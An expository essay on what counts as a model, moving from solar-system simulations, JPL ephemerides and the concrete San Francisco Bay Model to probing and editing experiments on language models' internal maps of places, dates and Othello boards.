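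Those later runs used averaged equations, which track the slow changes in the shape and tilt of each orbit but leave out the planet's position along it. Laskar had developed a version that advanced 500 years per step and ran about a thousand times faster than the full equations. Averaged equations become less accurate near a collision and can't predict where Mars will be next month, but they can be used to find out how often Mercury's orbit becomes dangerous with much less computation.

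In one of the 2,501 runs, Mars's orbit became elongated too, and the inner solar system became unstable after about 3.3 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 further simulations from around that point. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, Venus hit the Earth in 18, and Mercury hit it in one. These counts apply only once the planets have reached that unstable state, so they are not the chances of a collision starting from today.

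*Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) questions whether the program handled that one run correctly. The planets' total energy should stay constant, so a change in the computed total reveals an error in the calculation. The paper notes that the breakdown came only after this error had grown and Mercury's orbit had become extremely elongated, and raises the possibility that the steps were too coarse to follow Mercury's close passes. In the paper's own 1,600 runs, the Earth's orbit never became unstable.

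The concern about the calculation is reasonable, but the absence of trouble in 1,600 runs is weak evidence. If the true chance were one in 2,501, 1,600 runs would still have a 53 per cent chance of producing no such case. *On the long-term stability of the Solar System* (2022) reports one collision between the Earth and Mars in 2,880 runs, so more than one calculation supports the possibility.

Of those 2,880 runs, 1,920 included the weak pull of passing stars. Mercury hit Venus in 20 of these (1.0 per cent) and in 4 of the 960 runs without stars (0.4 per cent). With so few collisions, the difference could be chance.

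Researchers can also change the law of gravity in a simulation. When Laskar left out Einstein's corrections to Newton's law, the chance of a collision within 5 billion years rose from about 1 per cent to 60 per cent. The long axis of Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and without the corrections its rate is closer to one associated with Jupiter's orbit, so Jupiter's small pulls on Mercury can build up more easily. Laskar suggests that the planets' survival is indirect support for Einstein's theory. The support is modest, because the planets would still have a 40 per cent chance of avoiding a collision without the corrections.

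Each run takes four months, which is a lot of computing, but nobody can observe 2,501 solar systems for 5 billion years to see how often Mercury crashes.

### Simulate once, then look it up

Astronomers who want to know where Mars is tonight usually look up its position in an ephemeris that someone else has made with a simulator, rather than simulate the solar system themselves. Park, Folkner and colleagues (2021) describe two ephemerides made at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441*. They computed orbits step by step and fitted them to observations from the ground and from space. Data from the Juno spacecraft, for instance, greatly improved the computed orbit of Jupiter. DE440 covers the years 1550 to 2650.

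The file stores formulas rather than a list of dates and positions. As *Basic Celestial Mechanics* (2016) explains, the makers of an ephemeris divide time into intervals and describe each coordinate within an interval by a sum:

a₀T₀(x) + a₁T₁(x) + a₂T₂(x) + …

Here x runs from −1 at the start of the interval to 1 at its end. T₀ is 1, T₁ is x, T₂ is 2x² − 1, and so on. These Ts are the same for every planet and every interval, so only the coefficients, a₀, a₁, a₂ and the rest, have to be stored. If the coefficients were 3, 2 and 0.5, the coordinate three quarters of the way through the interval, where x = 0.5, would be 3 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 3.75. Cassese and colleagues found that their program could calculate the positions and velocities of the Sun, the Moon and the planets (including Pluto) in less than 60 millionths of a second.

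A reader can use a few coefficients to calculate positions at any moment within an interval. But each interval needs its own coefficients, so the file grows with the period it covers. NAIF, the JPL group that distributes these ephemerides, lists DE440 at 114 megabytes. DE441 covers about 28 times as many years and is about 27 times as large. A simulator's starting list, by contrast, stays the same size however far ahead the user wants to look.

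Like other stored answers, the coefficients stay the same when the facts change, so they are wrong for a heavier Sun. Jorbit normally calculates an asteroid's path step by step but looks up the planets' positions in DE440. If someone gave the asteroid the mass of Jupiter, the planets would still follow their old paths. Cassese and colleagues accept this inconsistency because it saves a great deal of work and keeps the results close to JPL's.

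For another kind of question, they combine stored answers with simulation. It is fairly easy to find where one asteroid will be on a given night, but much harder to find which of the 1.4 million asteroids will be in a given patch of sky, because that in principle means locating all of them. They therefore simulated every asteroid from 2000 to 2040 and stored its path across the sky as coefficients, which take up about 120 gigabytes. A rough search of these takes less than a second. If the user needs more precision, the program uses the rough search to make a shortlist and simulates only the asteroids on it.

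### A bay in a warehouse

In the 1950s, computers could not simulate a tidal estuary in useful detail, so the US Army Corps of Engineers built a concrete simulator of San Francisco Bay and ran water through it. The philosopher Michael Weisberg uses it as a standard example of a "concrete" model, by which he means a physical object rather than a set of equations or a program.

The Army Corps of Engineers built the model mainly to test a plan by John Reber, a schoolteacher and theatre producer. He proposed closing off the northern and southern parts of the bay with two huge dams that would carry roads and railways. Freshwater lakes would replace the salt water behind them, according to the Water Education Foundation's *Bay Model*. The Northern California Geological Society's *Army Corps of Engineers San Francisco Bay Model* links the plan to worries about water supply and traffic. Pacific Standard's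 *The Fitness of Physical Models* reports that newspapers across California supported the plan, Congress held hearings, and the Corps was ordered to use a model to find out whether it would work.

The model covers about an acre and a half of a former shipyard warehouse in Sausalito, just north of San Francisco. It is a thousand times smaller than the bay horizontally but only a hundred times smaller vertically, so water 5 metres deep in the bay is 5 centimetres deep in the model. At the horizontal scale it would have been 5 millimetres deep, and surface tension and friction would have distorted the flow.

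The vertical scale also determines how fast the tides move. A tide travels through shallow water at a speed of √(gh), where g is the strength of gravity and h is the depth. The model's water is a hundred times shallower than the bay's, so the tide moves at a tenth of the speed. It has a thousandth of the distance to cover, so it takes a hundredth of the time. The bay's cycle of two high and two low tides, which lasts 24 hours and 50 minutes, should therefore take about 15 minutes in the model. The Water Education Foundation gives 14 minutes.

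Because the model uses two different scales, its water surface slopes ten times as steeply as the bay's, and the water would run too fast over a smooth bed. By the usual equations for shallow water, the model's bed needs a friction coefficient about ten times as high as the bay's. The engineers fixed large numbers of upright copper strips to the concrete to slow the water down.

They could not calculate the right roughness for every channel, so they adjusted it by trial. They compared the model's tides, currents and salinity with measurements from the real bay, and changed the strips until the two agreed well enough. Only then could they add Reber's dams, run the tides again and measure the difference. Testing of the plan began in 1959. The results counted against it, and nobody built the dams.

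Those results deserved much more confidence than any from a formula fitted only to past tide records, but less than those of a gravity simulator. Such a formula would have contained nothing about dams. The model used real water, which could not flow uphill or pass through a barrier, with or without the dams, and nobody had to put those facts in. But the engineers had fitted the model's roughness to currents that the dams would change, and nobody could compare the results with a real dammed bay. Astronomers, by contrast, have tested a gravity simulator's main rule in many different arrangements of bodies.

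### Does a model have to be compressed?

Andreas describes his map as a compressed, "low-dimensional" representation of the solar system, meaning that a few numbers are enough to specify it. The gravity simulator is also low-dimensional. Apart from the fixed masses, 9 × 6 = 54 numbers describe its state at any moment.

No short list of numbers describes the state of the Bay Model. Each litre of its water contains about 3 × 10^25 molecules, and even if we treat the water as a smooth fluid, its speed and saltiness can vary from point to point. Unlike the concrete model, a computer simulation of the bay has to simplify this, usually by dividing the water into a limited number of cells.

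The concrete bay still meets both of Andreas's conditions, so a model need not be low-dimensional. Nobody had stored the effects of Reber's dams in it, and once it was working, the engineers could test a new barrier by putting it in place and running the tides. That took far less effort than damming the real bay.

The Bay Model is compressed in another sense. Its builders had to supply only the shape and roughness of the bed, the tides and the flow of the rivers, which is far less than a list of every current under every possible arrangement of dams. But this follows almost directly from the rule against stored answers, so it doesn't give us a reason to add compression as a further condition.

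A model can be as large and complex as its target. JPL keeps full-size working copies of its Mars rovers on Earth so that engineers can try out a difficult manoeuvre before sending the commands to Mars. Each copy has roughly as many parts as the original, but engineers can use it to answer questions about the original at much less cost and risk. The copy still differs in some respects, such as weighing more on Earth than the original does on Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that no scale model is faithful in every way.

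Compression matters more when the model has to fit inside a brain or a computer program. Their storage is limited and can't hold a working copy of a bay, so any model in them has to leave out most of the detail. Compactness can also be evidence that a device isn't storing its answers, as it was for Levesque's adding books.

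## Places and dates inside language models

The designers of a language model don't give it a map or a timeline, and nobody can tell just by looking at the billions of numbers in its neural network whether training has produced anything like one. In 2023, two researchers at MIT recovered rough coordinates for thousands of places from the internal activity of Meta's Llama-2 language models. They took this as evidence that language models learn "literal world models". Critics replied that the researchers had found only correlations, and later work has measured how much of the map can be recovered from simple word statistics alone.

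### How a probe works

When Llama-2 receives a name such as "Marseille", a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The smallest Llama-2, which has 7 billion weights, uses lists of 4,096 numbers and passes them through 32 layers. Each layer adjusts every list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. After the final layer, the network uses the last list to score every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights so that the actual next tokens in a huge body of text tend to get high scores, without anyone choosing what any of the 4,096 numbers will stand for.

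A probe is a simple function that estimates a fact about the world from one of these lists. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results:

latitude ≈ w₀ + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

Here a₁ to a₄₀₉₆ are the numbers at the last token of the name, after a chosen layer. A researcher takes thousands of places with known latitudes and finds the weights that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The language model doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on places left out of the fitting.

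Andreas explains that the probe has to be simple because the success of a large neural network might show only that the probe had learned the task. In the extreme case, a probe could use the language model's activity only to identify the name, then look up the coordinates in a gazetteer stored in its own weights. The coordinates would come from the probe, just as the moves of the waterfall that plays chess come from whoever interprets it. A linear probe for latitude has only 4,097 weights, which is too few to store the positions of 30,000 unrelated places but enough to store a list of countries, which turned out to matter.

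Even linear probes can find patterns that a network doesn't use, because a weighted sum of thousands of numbers is quite flexible. Li and colleagues suggest a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised in 2019. The researcher replaces the trained network with a random function that produces lists of numbers of the same length, then fits the same kind of probe. If that probe fails, the pattern found in the trained network probably comes from how that network processes the input.

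### Six sets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected three sets of places and three sets of people, works and events with known dates. They ran every name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and fitted linear probes to the activity after each layer. The table gives the accuracy of the probes about 60 per cent of the way through the smallest and largest models:

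| Names | Number | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines (date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

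The scores are R² values on names not used to fit the probe. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. Perfect estimates score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

The probes' accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. More flexible probes, with a layer of 256 artificial neurons, did little better than linear ones. Putting a question about latitude and longitude before the name made almost no difference, so the activity contained the position even without the question. Putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes noticeably less accurate.

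Gurnee and Tegmark also described how a probe could succeed without any map in the network. Suppose the network's activity contains a number that is 1 for places in France and 0 for all others, and a similar number for every other country. A probe could multiply the French number by 46, the Norwegian one by 61, and so on, and add the results. It would put every French town at 46 degrees north and get a high score. But the network would contain only country labels, and the geography would be in the probe's weights, which the researchers fitted to real coordinates.

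To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, fitted the probe to the rest of the world, and tried it on the missing country. They scored each estimate by the share of all the probe's estimates that lay closer to the place's true position. A perfect probe would score 0 and a random one 0.5. For the largest model, the average score was 0.07 when the probe had seen other places in the same country, and 0.16 when it had not. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right distance. They called this weak evidence that the network represents relative positions and that the probe learns how to convert them into latitude and longitude. The evidence for dates was much stronger, since leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the score only from 0.115 to 0.119.

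The researchers also looked for single neurons, the individual numbers computed inside a layer, whose values tracked place or time. In the smallest model, one neuron had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a sentence ending "was written in 19", set that neuron to a series of fixed values, and recorded which digit the model rated most likely to come next. Changing the neuron's value changed the most likely decade for the song, the film and the book they show. This kind of experiment, in which researchers deliberately change a network's internal activity to see how its output changes, is called an intervention. It gives better evidence than a probe does that the network uses the information, though this one covers only one neuron and a few titles.

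### Cities in the Atlantic

When the paper appeared, there was already a debate about what language models learn from text. According to *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained on text learns a compressed, usable representation of the world that produced the text. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attributes the success of language models to approximate retrieval from a vast store of training text, which would make them much more like a lookup table.

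Marcus had little doubt about Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion. He pointed out that the published map placed dozens of cities far out in the Atlantic. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and his frequent co-author, added that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees without joining its ends. Fiji, at about 178 degrees east, and Samoa, at about 172 degrees west, are 10 degrees apart on a globe but 350 degrees apart on that line.

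Both faults could easily come from the probe. Suppose the activity for a little-known town leaves it equally likely that the town is in Ohio, at 83 degrees west, or in England, at 1 degree west. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is halfway between them, at 42 degrees west, in the ocean. A dot in the Atlantic may therefore mean that the activity contains too little information about the town. The break in the longitude line also comes from the researchers' choice to have the probe estimate longitude. They could have had it estimate positions on a sphere instead, and a longitude probe can't show whether the network's own arrangement of places wraps around.

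Davis's other objection is harder to answer. He proposed taking a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and asking the network how far it is from a city the probe places correctly. If the network calculates distances from the positions the probe recovers, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount. Davis bet "very long odds" that it wouldn't be. If he is right, the recovered map is not the one the network uses, and the network gets its distances some other way, perhaps from stored answers or from a better map that the probe didn't recover. Marcus thinks that something nobody can use for anything further hardly counts as a model.

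Experiments described by Andreas support the suspicion that a probe and the network may extract different information from the same activity. His colleagues compared what probes recovered from a language model with the model's own answers. The probes were slightly more accurate overall, but each was right in many cases where the other was wrong. For instance, a probe might indicate that the singer Sting is not a police officer while the model, asked directly, answers that he is.

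In a later essay, Marcus defined world models as persistent, stable, updatable internal representations of some set of entities, such as a database of people and their addresses. As an example of how language models fall short, he noted that ChatGPT called the actor Harry Shearer British, although Wikipedia and many other pages it had presumably been trained on give his birthplace as Los Angeles. He also complained that nobody can point to the part of the network that holds its facts about a given person. Probes are an attempt to do that. But a database also gives the same answer however someone words the question, and a probe's success doesn't show that a language model will.

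An earlier essay in the same debate, *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, argues that people don't meet such a standard either. A five-year-old who was asked the questions Marcus had used to test GPT-3, an older language model, got 73 per cent right, against GPT-3's 63. The essay suggests that people's messy habits of thought, when they work well, approximate a neat formal model. This is a fair warning against setting the standard for networks too high, but it doesn't help settle whether Llama-2 uses its map.

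### Maps from word counts

Marcus also complained that the discovery was old. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan had recovered the relative positions of cities from text with latent semantic analysis, a method that gives words similar lists of numbers if they appear in similar passages. In 2012 Louwerse and Nick Benesh found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of the fictional Middle-earth.

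Suppose, for example, that four towns, A, B, C and D, lie in that order along a road, and that people mention nearby towns together more often than distant ones. A body of text mentions each pair of neighbouring towns together 40 times, towns two apart 20 times, and A and D 10 times. If 40 mentions correspond to one unit of distance and each halving adds another unit, neighbours are one unit apart, A and C are two, and A and D are three. Only one order and its mirror image fit these distances, so a reader can work out the towns' layout even if no sentence gives a town's position. Real text is much noisier, but it contains many clues of this sort.

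Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this earlier work but said it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They didn't try the older methods on their own data. Barenholtz (2026) has now done so in *World Properties without World Models*. He used a static vector for each word, a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words it appears near. He then averaged the vectors of the words in each name, without running the name through a network. A linear probe on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

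He also looked at which words had vectors most similar to those of place names in different parts of the world. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were closer to places in the east, while "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities, were closer to places in the west. "Dengue" was closer to places in the south. No single word gives a coordinate, but a probe can estimate one by adding up thousands of such hints.

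Averages can't distinguish between places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried giving each Wikipedia article its own vector, calculated from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares these vectors with two language models on the same 5,984 places, none of which he used for fitting. The last column gives the correlation between estimated and true latitude after subtracting each country's average from both.

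| What the probe reads | R² (latitude, longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

The article vectors match Pythia, a smaller language model, on R², but their median error is twice as large. They also have an advantage because somebody has already identified which place each name refers to. Even so, word associations can explain much of the accuracy that seemed to require a map.

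An R² of 0.9 is also weaker evidence of geographic knowledge than it may seem. Barenholtz gave each place the average coordinates of its true country and got an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Anyone who knew which country each place was in could therefore beat Llama-2 with a list of two numbers per country. For dates, a list of centuries scored 1.00, and no system came close to correctly ordering people who had died in the same century. Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' advantage comes from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century.

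One of Barenholtz's experiments suggests that this slightly understates what Llama-2 contains. He removed everything in the model's activity that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. On a slightly larger set of places, the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. This is probably because almost all the squared error in a map of the whole world comes from getting the country wrong, so fitting the original probe did little to capture smaller differences. Some of what remained was also in the static word vectors. When he removed that too, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, so some information about where places lie within their country was not linearly predictable from the word vectors.

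Leaving out whole continents gave a much worse result than leaving out countries. For every system, the probe did worse on the missing continents than guessing their average would have. With the Americas missing, half of Llama-2's longitude estimates there were wrong by more than 150 degrees. If the network arranged the world on a single uniform sheet, a probe fitted to the other continents should have been able to extend the scale across the Atlantic. Gurnee and Tegmark had guessed that the arrangement is a patchwork, in which the network places each item relative to nearby reference points at several scales. The failure fits that guess at least as well as it fits a list of countries. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, the language models did poorly but slightly better than guessing the average (0.19 for Llama-2), while the static vectors did worse than guessing the average.

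The largest model he tested was the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2, which was already old by 2026. Larger models might show finer detail, and he recommends running the same comparison on them.

### A definition that a researcher can test

Li and colleagues wanted to replace this kind of argument with conditions that an experimenter could check. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's camera takes a picture of a living room, and a network turns the picture into motor commands. The network contains a world model if a simple function can turn its internal activity into the robot's position on a floor plan of the room.

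In general, they start with a world W and an observation function α, which turns the world into the network's input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns this input into internal activity, and the rest turns the activity into output. The model M is a simplified description of the world. A function φ leads straight from the world to this description, and a probe g leads to it from the activity. The network contains the model if both routes arrive at the same place:

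g(f₁(α(world))) = φ(world)

In practice the two sides only need to agree approximately, but both φ and g must be simple. Otherwise a researcher could choose an arbitrarily complicated g and define the model as whatever came out.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the "sentiment neuron" that Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017, in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The same scheme also fits the place maps:

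| Part of the definition | Sentiment neuron | Place maps |
|---|---|---|
| World | Reviewers and their feelings | The Earth |
| Observation | Someone writes a review | Someone writes a place's name |
| Input | The text of the review | The name |
| Internal activity | The values of all the neurons | The 4,096 numbers at the last token |
| Probe (g) | Reading one neuron | A linear function |
| Modelled state (M) | Whether the writer is pleased | Latitude and longitude |
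| Direct route (φ) | A person labels the review | A person consults an atlas |

The equation alone admits some trivial cases, so they add further conditions.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. Reading one neuron corresponds to reading one character of the review, and no single character shows whether the reviewer was pleased. The place maps are harder to judge. Li and colleagues note that word co-occurrence counts already contain rough linear maps, and they say that more work is needed before anyone can call Gurnee and Tegmark's maps learned. Barenholtz did some of that work. He averaged the numbers that Llama-2 assigns to each token of a name before the first layer, and a linear probe on that average reached an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. After the layers had processed the name, a probe reached 0.88 for both.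 If the input is the name, much of the map is learned. But if we take the whole body of training text as the data, fixed associations from that text account for most of the map, and only the remainder might be something more.

The second condition, *emergent*, rules out models that a simple function could compute from the network's output. If Radford's team had trained their network to label reviews as happy or unhappy, we would expect to find the label inside it. Nobody trained Llama-2 to output coordinates, so its maps seem to qualify. A strict test would be harder to pass, because Llama-2 outputs scores for 32,000 possible next tokens, and a weighted sum of those scores might well reproduce the coordinates.

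A model is *causal* if it predicts how some aspect of the output will change when a researcher changes the internal activity. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at one value, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote positive ones. The neuron controls the sentiment but doesn't determine the next character, so the model is incomplete. Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with the time neuron provides similar evidence for dates. The evidence for places is weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark found neurons that track latitude and longitude, but a convincing test would change Marseille's location inside the network to Norway and check whether the answers about its climate, language and neighbours changed to match.

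Finally, Li and colleagues call a model *local* if it works only for some states of the world or some inputs. They suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system. The place maps are clearly local. They work for places that people often look up on Wikipedia, get worse after a string of random tokens, and contain little about New York City's streets.

The definition covers only what Andreas would call map-type models. It concerns whether a network represents the current state of the world, and the results of actions are left to future work. A network could therefore satisfy every condition without being able to predict how that state will change.

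### Moving Sundar Pichai to Apple

Researchers can also use linear probes to change what a network represents. If the activity for "Sundar Pichai" contains a component that a probe decodes as "works for Google", a researcher can subtract it and add the component for "works for Apple". Andreas describes this experiment on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. When his colleagues typed that Pichai worked for Apple, the model still called him the CEO of Google. After they changed the activity, it described him as an Apple executive, but as a vice president rather than CEO.

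But if someone then asks who runs Google, without mentioning Pichai, the model still gives his name, because the researchers changed only the numbers for his name and not those for "Google". Andreas compares this with cutting out a piece of a map, pasting it somewhere else, and expecting the rest to stay consistent. If someone cut Marseille out of a map of France and pasted it beside Oslo, they could measure its new distances with a ruler, but the motorway from Lyon would end at a hole. Finding out what would be different if Pichai ran Apple, including who would run Google, requires working through the consequences, and Andreas doubts that a single linear change can do that.

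His team's other edits also had uneven results. When they changed the activity for "fork" so that the model treated forks as tools for chopping wood, the model became more likely to describe forks as dangerous and as having handles, which makes sense. But it also gave forks a property that belongs to trees. An edit meant to make the model place Vladimir Putin in Denmark failed.

Andreas's colleagues also tested how often a single linear function could imitate the network's step from a name to a related fact. It worked well from a country to its largest city but poorly from a company to its CEO, even though the models often gave the right CEO. So even if a linear edit to the activity for "Pichai" can change which company the model links to him, there may be no equally simple way to change which person it links to "Google".

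Other editing methods change the network's weights, so in principle they could affect every question at once, but Andreas says they don't seem to. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested several such methods on about 5,000 edits. For example, after editing a model to include the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, they checked whether its answers also identified him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The methods generally failed to make consistent changes of this kind, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

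In ordinary training, too, a network can learn a fact in only one direction. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but only 33 per cent when given the parent's name and asked for the famous child. Part of that gap could exist because people write less about the parents. But the researchers also trained models on invented facts that always appeared in one order, and when they reversed the question, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The survey of a hundred towns doesn't have this weakness, because a reader calculates the distance from A to B and from B to A using the same four numbers.

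## Game boards and story situations tracked by networks

A network can learn Marseille's position once because it doesn't change. In a story or a game, each new line can change the facts, including unstated ones. For example, if someone pours the first beaker into the second, the first is now empty, even if the writer never says so. A network that tracks such changes has more than a map of fixed facts. To count as an orrery, it would also need a rule for getting from each state to the next.

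### Beakers and locked doors

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested two language models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text, after training them further to predict what came next in each. One kind described the coloured liquid in each of several beakers, then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix the liquids. The other came from simple text adventures, in which a player opens doors and picks up keys. Andreas explains that keeping track of the beakers' contents helps a network predict the text, because the instructions never ask anyone to empty an empty beaker.

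They then fitted linear probes to judge whether statements such as "the second beaker has 2 green" were true. They counted an object as correct only if the probe judged every statement about it correctly. For comparison, they tested two guessing methods that use no network, and a network with random weights.

| What gives the answer | Beakers right | All beakers right at once | Adventure objects right | Whole adventure state right |
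|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on a random network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

Most beakers end up as they began, so guessing that nothing has changed is usually right. The probe on T5 scores 75 per cent for beakers, which means it corrects only about a third of the mistakes that come from this guess. In the adventures it corrects about five sixths of the mistakes made by the better of the two guesses, but it still gets the whole situation right only about half the time.

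To check that the networks used this information, the researchers took two texts with the same opening description. The first text ended by draining one beaker, and the second ended by draining another. The researchers copied the network's activity for the second beaker's description from the second run into the first. This produced a combination that neither text described, in which both beakers were empty. T5 then wrote an instruction that made sense with both beakers empty 75 per cent of the time, compared with 38 and 29 per cent for the two original texts.

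In his lecture, Andreas himself raised a deflating explanation. The network may just store, with each object, everything the text has said about it, and the probe may just check whether a particular fact is there. He thought this was probably true, with the addition that the network also stores what the text implies. This matters because the word "empty" may never appear in the text. However, the information is not neatly separated by object. In the adventures, a probe that looked for one object's state at the mentions of a different object did only one to three percentage points worse.

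These experiments can't show whether the network updates its record line by line. BART and T5 process the whole text in both directions before they write anything, so their representations of the words in the opening description can already reflect the last instruction.

### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows only where players put their discs, so a reader has to work out every capture to know the colours on the board.

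In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square that starts empty. The researchers did not give it the rules or describe the board, including which squares were neighbours. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

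Two pieces of evidence suggest that the network did not memorise the games. Twenty million games contain over a billion moves, while *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives the network's size as 25 million weights. The first team also ran a more direct test, training another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. In games that did begin with C5, the copy's top choice was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time. Some of the boards in those games can also arise from other openings, but the sequences of moves were new.

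A second version learned from only about 140,000 championship games, and its top choice was illegal 5 per cent of the time. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer games, because the championship games were also far less varied than random ones.

### Mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. Slightly more flexible probes, with one hidden layer, misclassified 1.7 per cent at the network's best layer, but at least 25 per cent when applied to a random network. The researchers concluded that the trained network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

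Earlier probes were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT instead records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

The change of labels makes such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which player that is. If m is 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that doesn't, and t is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then the disc's colour is m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of m and t, but not their product. If Black is to move in half the positions, m alone gives no information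 about the colour.

A rough calculation fits this explanation. A game starts with 60 of the 64 squares empty and each move fills one, so on average about 47 per cent of the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 47 + 53/2 = 73.5 per cent of the time. The linear black-and-white probes did only a little better, scoring between 75 and 80 per cent.

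A probe may fail only because the researcher chose unsuitable labels. And if a more complicated probe succeeds, it may be doing some of the computation itself, such as multiplying m by t.

### Changing a disc and watching the moves

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells a thought experiment about this network. Suppose you are playing Othello and something outside your window calls out legal moves. You then find a grid made of two kinds of seed that matches the exact position on your board. You would conclude that the caller was keeping track of the game. You could check by swapping one seed for the other kind and seeing whether the next call changes.

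Li, Hopkins and colleagues did the equivalent inside the network. They adjusted its activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then let the network continue. If the altered board had nine legal moves, for example, they compared those with the network's nine top-rated moves. They added up the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed, so each wrong move counted twice. Scored against the altered board, the network's moves averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, so at most 6 edited boards in 100 had any wrong move. On 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play, the average with the edit was 0.06.

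Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a fixed list of numbers for the chosen square. Changing one disc makes different moves legal depending on where the other discs are, so a fixed list could produce the right moves only if the network combined it with what it had recorded about the rest of the board. This answers the objection that the edit bypasses any board and pushes the network directly towards certain moves.

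In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell asks what uses a model when the model is inside a machine. In Othello-GPT, earlier layers produce a record of the board, and later layers use it to score moves. The interventions show that the later layers use this record, whereas a probe shows only that it can be read from outside the network.

The later layers use the board state while still computing it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had to repeat their edit in several successive layers, because each layer also draws on unedited information from earlier moves. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour. Minsky warned of a similar problem when he doubted that one could separate the part that holds the knowledge from the part that uses it.

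The network can also find legal moves without first working out the whole board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so a cruder method may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its late moves as expected, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

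### Hundreds of small rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, argues that the network works out the state of the board using many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 has probably changed hands. Lin and colleagues don't rule out that the network also uses a single neat procedure, but their best guess is that it doesn't.

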